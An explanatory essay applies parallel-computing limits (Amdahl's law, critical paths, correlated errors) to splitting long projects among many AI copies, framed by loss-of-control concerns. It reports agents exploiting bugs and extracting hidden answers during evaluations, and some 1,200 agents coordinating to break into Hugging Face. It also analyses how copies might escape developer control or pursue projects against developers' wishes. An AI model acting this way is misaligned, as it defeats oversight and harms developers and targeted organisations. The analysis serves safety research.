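# Sequential dependencies as limits on splitting long projects among many AI copies

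## One long-running agent or many short-running copies

Two steps of a project have a sequential dependency when one cannot start until the other has finished. Builders cannot put up the walls of a house before the foundation has set, and programmers cannot debug code before someone has written it. Such dependencies limit how much extra workers can speed up a project. This limit now matters for AI agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps towards a goal), because anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of one model at once. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model with its own context, the text and results available to it while it works.

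A project that would take a skilled person six months contains about 130 working days of work. If a model is reliable only on tasks of about a day, the project must be split into about 130 pieces, and how much a thousand copies can speed it up depends on which pieces need the results of others. If the pieces are independent, like 130 separate manuals to translate, 130 copies finish in a day and the other 870 have nothing to do. If each piece needs the result of the one before, the project takes 130 steps and only one copy works at a time. Most real projects fall somewhere in between. For example, a project with ten successive stages, each made up of 13 independent pieces, takes ten days and never uses more than 13 copies at once.

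### The time horizon in late 2026

The "day" in this example is a time horizon, meaning the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the non-profit evaluator METR, introduced the 50% version. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve of each model's chance of success against task length to find the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long a copy can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according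 to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

In 2025 the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. Models have since improved beyond what the tests can reliably measure. METR gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026, but the same chart labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in its January revision of the suite, but when a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the results provide little information about the upper end of the curve. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure.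 When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs or extracted hidden answers.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). For the newest figure, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks, which required them to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,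 2026).

A work-week horizon at a 50% success rate is also well short of reliable, as Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview drops to about four hours. In February, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was more cautious still and said that agents could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. Figures from real work are lower than those from benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents had a success rate of 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' data to calculate horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. The benchmark-based estimates he compares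 them with are 33 and 41 times as long. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faulty tools.

Part of the gap probably comes from how METR measures task length. Its human testers start each task with little context, like a new hire, and someone who knows the project would often need much less time. Even so, the choice of measure greatly changes how many pieces the project must be split into. Six months of work is 26 pieces of a week each, or about 3,900 pieces of 16 minutes each. The example's "reliable on a day" is a generous round number for a late-2026 model.

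### Person-months and calendar months

A person-month is the amount of work one person does in a month, whereas a calendar month is a period of elapsed, or wall-clock, time. One person working for six months and six people working for one month both put in six person-months, but they won't necessarily produce the same result.

METR's testing shows how a project can take much longer than the part of it that runs in parallel. For each model, METR launches six independent runs of every task, around 1,000 runs in all. No run waits for another, so the whole batch should take about a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. Staff first set up access to the model and adjust the software around it on a small set of practice tasks. Then infrastructure breaks and runs need restarting, several people check the runs flagged for cheating, and the analysis can begin only after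 any rescoring. Extra copies don't speed up most of these steps, which come before or after the parallel runs.

METR makes the same distinction when deciding what counts as a task. It would regard a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies could share them out. Its main example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Total work is therefore a poor guide to how hard a project is for a model with a short horizon. A model that manages an hour at a time may be able to do six person-months of translation easily but be unable to do six person-months of debugging on one system.

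### Why the question matters for loss of control

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines several dangers, including loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can restrain them. It describes systems that tamper with the training of their successors, or that keep operating in persistent networks outside their developer's computers. Many such scenarios involve projects that would probably take skilled people months or longer. A time horizon of one day is therefore reassuring only if many copies together cannot do what one copy cannot do alone, and METR's time-horizon tests were not designed to find that out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's caveat: "None of our tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents." METR added that having to coordinate or compete with other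 agents would probably make tasks harder.

Developers already run thousands of AI copies, and Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once models reach expert level at about today's running costs. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each assigned to a cybersecurity evaluation in isolation from the rest, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows that copies can work together without anyone having planned it, but not whether such a group could stay coordinated on a project for months.

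Six months of work, or 1,040 hours, is 26 times as long as a 40-hour work week, which is 4.7 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a single agent would progress from week-long to six-month projects in roughly 17 months, by the spring of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite similar, tentative extrapolations in which months-long AI research projects are automated by mid-2028. Some projects of this size are already feasible if many copies can stand in for one long-running agent. Otherwise, they will become feasible in about 2028, provided that the trend holds and the tests resemble the work.

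Either condition could fail. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But it also found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move the result of the calculation above about four months earlier or later. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more basic problem. On 228 tasks and 26 models, he finds that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of human time therefore need not be equal steps in difficulty. If Naam is right about real research work, the starting point is minutes rather than a week, and the wait is much longer.

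### Three questions and three limits

Asking whether many copies can replace one long-running agent raises three questions: (i) how soon the copies can finish the project, (ii) whether they can finish it at all, and (iii) how much it would cost. The answers can differ for the same project.

Copies may be able to complete a project yet barely speed it up. The 130-step chain is an example, if each copy can pick up where the last one left off. Conversely, most of a project may split neatly, but if no copy can do one of the steps, the project never gets done. OpenAI reports that its agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, and in 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The lower rate matters more for a project that needs both kinds of work.

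Cost can rule out a plan that would otherwise work. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement; above it, the human is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors put in about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models, working separately with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and the models started from a record that people had already optimised heavily. The trial did not cover teams of copies, but it suggests that a thousand copies could cost a thousand times as much without a comparable return.

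Three things might keep the copies from closing the gap. One is that some steps can't start until others are finished. Amdahl's law, a formula for the gain from extra processors, and the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, both describe how this limits speed. To show how much a larger research workforce might matter, Chan and colleagues ask the reader to imagine today's researchers "ten times fewer or slower", as if the two were alike. Researchers who were ten times slower would take ten times as long over every step, but having ten times fewer researchers would not delay a project that is one long chain, as long as someone was left to do the next step.

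Another is coordination overhead, the time and tokens (the units of text that models read and write) spent dividing the work, communicating and merging the results. Each new copy starts in roughly the same position as METR's testers, capable but new to the project. Lee observes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and that goals may change along the way, so what one copy learns can change what many others should do next.

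Copies may also repeat each other's work or errors. Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons why adding researchers brings diminishing returns, and copies of a single model have more in common than the members of any human team. METR found repeated errors in GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts therefore produce at least one success on about two-thirds of these tasks, compared with 98% if failures were independent and each attempt had an even chance. Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. More than six attempts might solve a few of the remaining tasks, but on many of them another copy would probably fail too.

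Running the copies faster, unlike running more of them, shortens every step that consists of the model's own work, but it doesn't eliminate any steps. Someone also has to divide the six months of work into day-long pieces, and doing that well may require the long-range competence that the copies lack. Inside a company, a human researcher can do it for them, but copies that pursued a project against their developer's wishes would have to draw up the plan themselves.

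## How Amdahl's law and the critical path cap the gain from more copies

Suppose copies of a model are building a piece of software. Designing it takes one copy 40 hours. Ten modules follow, each 60 hours of work for one copy, and no module needs the results of another. Once all ten are ready, one copy spends 50 hours integrating them into a single program and then 30 hours testing it. A copy working alone would need 40 + 600 + 50 + 30 = 720 hours. More copies would finish sooner, but beyond some number, adding copies would no longer save time.

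### Amdahl's law

The simplest estimate divides the work into a part that only one worker at a time can do and a part that any number of workers can share equally. Let the whole job take one worker 1 unit of time, and let s be the serial fraction, the share that nobody can divide. N workers still need s for the serial part, but only (1 − s)/N for the rest. The speed-up, the time one worker needs divided by the time N workers need, is therefore

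S(N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. In the software project, design, integration and testing make up 120 of the 720 hours, so s is one sixth. Five copies give a speed-up of 3 and ten give 4, and no number of copies gives more than 6.

The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, although Amdahl (1967) contains no equations. He was replying to engineers who thought that single computers had reached their limits and that progress would come from connecting many. He observed that for about ten years, 40% of the instructions in production runs had gone on "housekeeping", or managing data. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and the housekeeping seemed to be sequential. He concluded that parallel processing could raise output five to seven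 times at most, which corresponds to a serial fraction of 14% to 20%. He thought effort spent on parallel speed was "wasted" unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. Likewise, only faster copies can shorten the 120 serial hours in the software project.

### Work, span and the bounds on time

Amdahl's law assumes that the parallel part of a project can be divided without limit. A thousand copies would then finish all ten modules in 36 minutes. But if only one copy can work on each module, 990 copies have nothing to do and the modules take 60 hours.

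A dependency graph captures this with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that must wait for it. The work is the total time of all the steps, here 720 hours. The span is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Here that chain runs from design through any one module to integration and testing, which takes 40 + 60 + 50 + 30 = 180 hours. *The Work-Span Cost Model*, a set of lecture notes (Westrick, 2025), calls the ratio of work to span the "parallelism" of a computation and gives it as the maximum possible speed-up. For this project the ratio is 4, while Amdahl's law alone would allow a speed-up of 6.

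N copies do at most N hours of work per hour, so the project takes at least work/N hours. It also takes at least as long as the span, because the tasks in the longest chain must be done in order.

How close a team gets to these bounds depends on how it assigns the steps. Under greedy scheduling, no worker is ever idle while a step is ready to start. An argument from Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, gives the longest such a schedule can take. Whenever a worker is idle, some other worker must be busy with a step on one particular chain of dependent steps; otherwise the idle worker would have had something to do. That chain is no longer than the span, and at most N − 1 workers are idle at once, so idle time adds up to at most (N − 1) × span. Working hours and idle hours together equal N times the duration. Dividing by N gives

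time ≤ span + (work − span)/N

*The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (Brent, 1974) proved the same bound for computations made of equal-sized operations. Greedy scheduling therefore never takes more than twice as long as the best possible schedule, as the MIT lecture *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops* (Chen, 2025) shows.

| Copies | Lower bound (hours) | Actual time (hours) | Greedy upper bound (hours) | Amdahl's law alone (hours) |
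|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| 2 | 360 | 420 | 450 | 420 |
| 5 | 180 | 240 | 288 | 240 |
| 9 | 180 | 240 | 240 | 187 |
| 10 | 180 | 180 | 234 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 181 | 121 |

Five copies build the modules in two rounds of 60 hours each. Nine copies also need two rounds, so the sixth to ninth copies save no time. The tenth saves 60 hours, and further copies save no more time.

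Much larger projects can keep a thousand copies busy. Chen's rule of thumb is that near-perfect speed-up requires about ten times as much parallelism as there are processors. A thousand copies would need a parallelism of 10,000, so a project with a span of 180 hours would need 1.8 million hours of work, or about 865 person-years.

Adding workers can slow a project down. In Graham's model, a worker who finishes a task immediately takes the first ready task on a fixed priority list and works on it until it is done. An extra worker changes who takes which task, so a long task that holds up many others may start later. Graham found that shortening tasks or removing dependencies can slow a project in the same way. If a team grows from n to m workers, the new schedule can take at most 1 + (n − 1)/m times as long as the old one. Going from ten copies to eleven could therefore add up to 82% to the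 project's time, but going from ten to a thousand could add less than 1%. A planner who can reorder the list can always avoid the loss from extra workers.

The same bounds can be used to estimate a project's parallelism from its running times, without knowing the dependency graph. *Homework 5*, an MIT exercise sheet (Amarasinghe, Leiserson and Ragan-Kelley, 2021), includes a problem about a program that takes 100 seconds on four processors and 10 seconds on 64. The four-processor run means the program's total work is at most 400 seconds, and the 64-processor run means its span is at most 10 seconds. Combined with the greedy bound, these limits put the parallelism between 37 and 105. In principle, someone could estimate a project's maximum speedup by timing a small and a large team of copies on it, as long as the copies wasted no time on coordination.

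### The critical path and slack

Project managers have planned around the longest chain, which they call the critical path, since the 1950s. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, describe a method that grew out of a study at the chemical company DuPont on whether computers could help manage engineering projects. For each job, planners ask what comes immediately before and after it and what can happen at the same time. By 1959 they had drawn diagrams of as many as 1,600 jobs.

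The calculation goes through the diagram twice. The first pass works forwards to find each job's earliest start, which is when the last of its predecessors finishes. The second works backwards from the completion date to find each job's latest finish, which is the latest it can end without delaying anything after it. The time available for a job runs from its earliest start to its latest finish. If the job needs all of that time, it is critical, and any delay to it delays the whole project. Otherwise, the time left over is slack, or "total float". The US Government Accountability Office's *Ten Best Practices* still asks government programmes to identify the critical path and the float.

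With ten copies, every step of the software project is critical. But if one module turns out to need 90 hours, the span rises to 210 hours and the other nine modules have 30 hours of slack each. Better or faster copies on those nine modules would not shorten the project. That would require shortening the 90-hour module or one of the three serial stages.

There is usually a limit to how much a job can be shortened. Kelley and Walker give each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take at any price. They also point out that a planner may have ten men available for a job when only five fit into the working space. In their diagrams, they count waiting for a delivery or for the authorisation of funds as a job, and it can be on the critical path even though nobody is working on it. AI copies would face similar waits whenever they needed hardware or somebody's approval.

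Uncertain durations add further delay, because a step with many predecessors has to wait for the slowest. If each of the ten modules has an independent 90% chance of being ready within 60 hours, the chance that all ten are ready by then is only 35%. A hundred modules would almost never all be ready on time. Kelley and Walker show how to calculate the probabilities of finishing at various times, but they found no satisfactory measure of how critical a job is when durations are uncertain.

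### Gustafson's reply: larger projects

In the 1980s, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States achieved speed-ups that Amdahl's law seemed to rule out. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reports results for three physics simulations with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for such programs. Sandia's speed-ups were between 1,016 and 1,021. Newspapers suggested that someone had disproved a basic law of computing, according to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a NASA report from May 1988.

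Nobody had disproved it. Amdahl's law compares one worker and many workers on the same job, and Gustafson argued that people with a more powerful computer hardly ever run the same job. They simulate a finer grid or more time steps, and they choose the size so that the run still takes an acceptable time. In the Sandia programs the parallel part grew almost exactly in line with the number of processors, while loading the program and similar serial tasks took as long as before. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, the "scaled speed-up" is

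N + (1 − N) × s′

The software project can grow in the same way, with a thousand copies building a thousand modules in 180 hours instead of ten, if design, integration and testing took no longer. Those serial stages would take two-thirds of the schedule, so Gustafson's formula gives a scaled speed-up of 1,000 − 999 × ⅔ = 334. Amdahl's formula gives the same result for the enlarged project, because the 120 serial hours are only 0.2% of its 60,120 hours of work. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson's serial share is a fraction of the time taken with many processors, whereas Amdahl's is a fraction of the time taken with one.

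Gustafson's result depends on serial stages staying small as everything else expands. He showed this only for three simulations, and it is doubtful for software. If integration and testing grew in proportion to the number of modules, they would take 8,000 hours and the speed-up would be only 8.4.

For a dangerous project, it matters whether whoever is running it can use a larger version. An AI system that has to build one particular piece of software to escape its developer's control gains nothing from being able to build a hundred times as much in the same period. It still needs at least 180 hours to finish. Amdahl's law and the span are the right tools for such a fixed goal. If the goal is instead to find security flaws in as many programs as possible, each additional program adds parallel work, and the damage done in a month can grow almost in proportion to the number of copies.

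More copies also help with some fixed goals, because there are many ways to reach them. Suppose any one of a hundred break-ins would be enough, and each has a 1% chance of success. If the chances are independent, a hundred copies trying one each at the same time have a 63% chance of at least one success in the time of a single attempt. The steps that follow the break-in still have to happen in order.

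### Ways to shorten the span

A different plan for the same result may have a shorter span, most obviously one that divides the work more finely. If copies can split each 60-hour module into two independent halves, 20 copies finish the project in 150 hours. If they can split each module into six independent ten-hour pieces, 60 copies finish in 130 hours. Dividing the modules further can't bring the total below the 120 hours of design, integration and testing, so the speed-up can't exceed the factor of 6 given by Amdahl's law.

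Finer division adds work. If a copy needs five hours to read the design before starting each piece, ten-hour pieces bring the modules' total work to 900 hours and the span to 135 hours. One-hour pieces raise the total to 3,600 hours and reduce the span only to 126. Chen's lecture describes the same trade-off in computer programs, where making pieces about ten times as long as the overhead, here the reading time, keeps the extra work to roughly 10%. By that rule, a module should stay in one or two pieces unless speed matters much more than total work.

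Who hands out the pieces also matters. A coordinator who takes one minute to brief each copy needs almost 17 hours to brief a thousand. If each briefed copy helps brief others, the number of briefed copies doubles each minute and the job takes ten minutes. Chen recommends this branching approach for programs with many small tasks.

Fixed interfaces can remove dependencies between modules. An interface is an agreement about what a module receives and returns. The ten modules are independent only because their interfaces were settled during the 40 hours of design. Otherwise, the copy writing each module might have to wait for the previous module to be finished, and in the worst case the ten modules would form a chain with a span of 720 hours. Spending longer on design can therefore shorten the project, even though design is itself serial. The risk is that an interface turns out to be wrong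 after ten copies have built on it.

A task that looks serial can sometimes be split if each piece returns more information than the final answer seems to require. In Westrick's example, a program has to find the highest running total in a list of numbers, where each running total depends on the one before. For the list 1, −2, 0, 3, −1, 0, 2, −3, the answer is 3, reached after the seventh number. Two workers can take half the list each if both report their half's sum as well as its highest running total. The left half has a sum of 2 and a highest running total of 2. The right half's highest running total, counted from its own start, is 1. Adding the left half's sum raises that to 3, which beats the 2 on the left. Repeated halving reduces the span from the length of the list to roughly its logarithm.

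Brent proved something similar for arithmetic. An expression with a thousand terms may look like a chain of 999 operations. However deeply it is nested, it can be rewritten so that about 3,000 processors can evaluate it in around 40 steps, though this may take up to ten times as many operations. Both examples rely on exact algebraic rules for combining partial results. Few steps in a software or research project have such rules.

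Stages can also overlap. Kelley and Walker assume that each job is complete before its successors begin, and planners can always define jobs so that this is true, often just by dividing them more finely. If writing the tests takes 20 of the 30 testing hours and requires only the design, an eleventh copy can write them while the others build modules. The span falls to 160 hours and the speed-up rises to 4.5. Overlap becomes risky when the later stage uses provisional results, because any change to them means redoing some of the work.

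A riskier method is to start a step before the outcome it depends on is known. Computer processors do this routinely. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "branch predictor" uses past patterns to guess which way a program will go, so the processor can keep working. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work.

With many copies, a project can run every possible version of the next steps at once instead of guessing which will be needed, as long as each step has few possible outcomes. If ten successive steps each end in a yes or a no that determines the next step, there is one version of step one, two of step two, four of step three, and so on up to 512 versions of step ten. Running them all at once takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 copies. Somebody then follows the answers from step one to step ten and discards the other 1,013 results,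 so ten steps take the time of one. But each further step roughly doubles the number of copies needed, and twenty steps would need more than a million. The number of steps that can be run at once therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies. If every step had ten possible outcomes instead of two, 1,111 copies would cover just four steps.

Prediction makes much better use of copies when outcomes are easy to guess. If ten copies work along the single most likely path and each guess is right 90% of the time, about 6.5 of the ten steps turn out to be useful on average, compared with about two when each guess is right half the time. In debugging or research, a step often ends in something nobody listed, such as an unexpected fault, and no copy will have prepared for it. Copies can also speculate only on work they can throw away, such as drafting replies to both a yes and a no,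 and not on actions they can't undo, such as sending a message.

### Computations that may be inherently sequential

Clever rewriting can turn some apparently serial computations into parallel ones, but most computer scientists think it can't do so for all of them. Their reasons involve two classes of problem, P and NC. P contains the problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NC contains the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Every problem in NC is also in P.

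A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and an efficient, highly parallel translation can turn every other problem in P into a case of it. The standard example is computing the output of a circuit of logic gates from its inputs. If this problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Decades of research have produced no method that puts it there, so many people regard P-complete problems as inherently sequential, but whether P and NC are the same class is still an open question.

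In a circuit, one gate's output can feed many others, whereas each intermediate result in Brent's expressions feeds only one later operation. This difference helps explain why no known method rewrites every circuit to have few sequential steps.

Even a proof would have limited significance for projects, because P-completeness concerns the hardest cases of a problem as the input grows without limit. A particular case of a P-complete problem can still allow a hundredfold speed-up. P-completeness also doesn't apply directly to a task such as "design a new chip", which has no precise mathematical definition.

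### What the formulas assume

All of these calculations require a complete list of steps, durations and dependencies, which real projects, such as debugging a complex system, rarely have. Westrick's graph represents the history of a computation, and the span of a conditional step depends on the condition's outcome, so a planner can only estimate the span before the work is done. According to *Scheduling Anomalies*, a set of teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College, finding the best schedule is computationally intractable in all but the most trivial cases, even when the durations are known. This is less of a problem because a greedy schedule takes at most twice as long as the best one.

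The formulas also assume that every step succeeds and that work never returns to an earlier step. If the final tests expose a basic flaw in the design, the copies may have to repeat the whole chain, which would increase the time for ten copies from 180 hours to 360.

Finally, Brent explicitly ignores the time that processors need to exchange and store data. Amdahl did allow for a similar delay. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, because each would sometimes have to wait for the other. Lin and colleagues propose a speed-up formula for AI agents modelled on Amdahl's, but they describe it as a back-of-envelope heuristic that nobody has validated. Other researchers have since tested Amdahl's law on teams of agents in controlled experiments.

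The formulas leave out failures and communication, which make a project slower than predicted, so 180 hours remains a minimum for the software project as planned. The formulas also assume that the list of dependencies is correct. A mistake in the list can lengthen the project, if the copies discover a new obstacle, or shorten it, if they find that a step they had been waiting for was unnecessary.

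## Carrying a long chain of steps with short-running copies

Extra copies cannot speed up a chain of 130 day-long steps, but copies that stay competent for only a day may still be able to finish it in a relay. One copy does the first step and saves the result, a new copy does the second step from there, and so on. The relay fails if an error goes uncorrected or if a copy lacks information that an earlier copy had.

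### How errors build up

If each step succeeds 90% of the time and any failure ruins the project, the chance that 20 steps in a row all succeed is only 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, and is 27% for the 130-step chain. The paper treats this calculation only as a baseline, because an agent can sometimes recover from a mistake.

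Cutting the work into shorter steps makes each step more reliable but also adds steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A task that a copy completes half the time would therefore split into four to six steps that each succeed 80% of the time, and the chance of all of them succeeding would be only 26% to 41%.

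Whether real tasks behave like this depends on how the risk of failure changes during a run. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. Splitting a task would then make no difference, because eight one-hour steps would all succeed as often as one eight-hour task. Ord has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on, which would favour one long run over a series of fresh starts. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that plotting success rates against task length can't establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Zhao instead analyses repeated runs of the same task. For five leading models in an older version of METR's data, this analysis suggests that the failure rate rises during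 at least part of a task, which would favour fresh copies. The result rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer version of the data it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

The clearer advantage of short steps is that someone can check the work between them.

### Repeating each step

Suppose three copies attempt every step and a perfect checker picks out a correct result whenever there is one. If the copies fail independently, all three fail 0.1% of the time, and the 20-step chain succeeds 98% of the time instead of 12%. Most of this gain comes from checking after every step. If the same 60 attempts went into three complete relays with a single check at the end, the chance that at least one relay succeeded would be 32%.

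This redundancy improves reliability but adds very little speed. With a perfect checker, a project could instead run one copy at a time and repeat any failed step, which would take about 22 rounds on average. Running three copies at once reduces that to 20.

Without a checker, the copies can vote on each step. At least two out of three are right 97.2% of the time, but if wrong copies agree with each other, the chance that the vote is right on all 20 steps is only 57%.

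Some steps may also be too hard for every copy. If each step has a 5% chance of being too hard, a 20-step chain succeeds at most 36% of the time, however many copies try. When such a step blocks the chain, the project needs a different plan, or a different model or person to do that step.

If each step in the 130-step chain is a day long and a model's 50% time horizon is also a day, ten independent tries per step and a perfect checker would complete the chain 88% of the time, using up to 1,300 attempts. But if even a few of the steps were like the tasks that GPT-5 failed in all six of METR's runs, ten tries might be no better than one.

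Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how far voting can extend a relay when the conditions are right. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and each move depends on the position left by the last. Their system asks a model for one move at a time and repeats the question until one answer leads by k votes. If the right move has probability p and there is a single wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

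p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 99%, a lead of three votes would give the whole chain a 34% chance of success, and a lead of four would raise that to 99% with little more than four calls per move. The system completed over a million steps without an error, using relatively small models. But voting did not shorten the chain, which would last 61 days if each move took five seconds.

The researchers defined the steps in advance. They note that voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. When most copies share a misconception, adding votes makes the wrong result more certain. The puzzle is also easy to pass from one copy to the next because the next copy needs to know only the position of the disks. Few research or software projects come with a predefined list of steps and a complete description of their current state.

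### How often copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to find the same steps difficult. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian of sets of repeated runs in METR's data. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

The table shows how this affects the 20-step chain when two copies attempt each step, each copy is right 90% of the time, and the checker is perfect.

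| Correlation between the two copies' results | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 99% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 90.9% | 15% |
| 1 (always the same) | 90% | 12% |

The most systematic measurements of this correlation come from Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Maximilien Ringelmann was a French researcher whose 1913 study found that people pulling a rope together each contributed less as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna calculate an effective team size, the number of independent copies that would provide as much information as the N actual ones. If the correlation between any two copies is ρ, the effective size is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). They let ρ vary with team size as c × N^−β, so the fraction of the team that counts is

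R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^−β)

If β is 0, the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but more slowly than the team.

The main experiments used three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. The questions were hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the "debate" version, it saw the other copies' answers before revising. In one control it saw only its own previous answer, and in another, answers to unrelated questions.

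For debating copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B, β was close to 0 on all three sets, and c was 0.85, 0.81 and 0.57. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to at most 1.2 independent ones on the multiple-choice and science questions and 1.8 on the word problems. On GPQA, all 30 copies agreed on the same wrong answer for 48% of the questions, so voting could not correct those errors. In both controls on the word problems, β rose to about 0.25 and the effective size reached about 6, but this larger figure mostly reflects the variety of wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether each answer was right, the ceiling was between 1.1 and 1.6 copies for every version.

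In the paper's results, the fitted c for copies that had not communicated was 0.93 on MMLU and 0.86 on GPQA, at least as high as after debate. This contradicts the paper's statement that independently sampled copies have no correlation by construction. Most of the correlation on these questions therefore comes from what the copies have in common, and preventing them from communicating would not remove it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found much the same when small models estimated unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

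Mixing models helps somewhat. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, teams drawn from three model families had fitted ceilings of 1.8 to 2.9 copies, but their measured effective sizes at 30 copies were only 1.3 to 2.3. Larger models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree more often when they are wrong.

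All of these studies used questions with short answers, and none gave the copies tools. A copy that can run its code and read the error message gets information it did not get from training. Bertalanič and Fortuna expect tools and checkers to reduce the correlation but did not test this.

### One long run or several fresh ones

A project with a fixed budget can use it to continue one run or to start again. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a field where work can be checked unusually well. Its agents write a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and software called Lean checks the proof.

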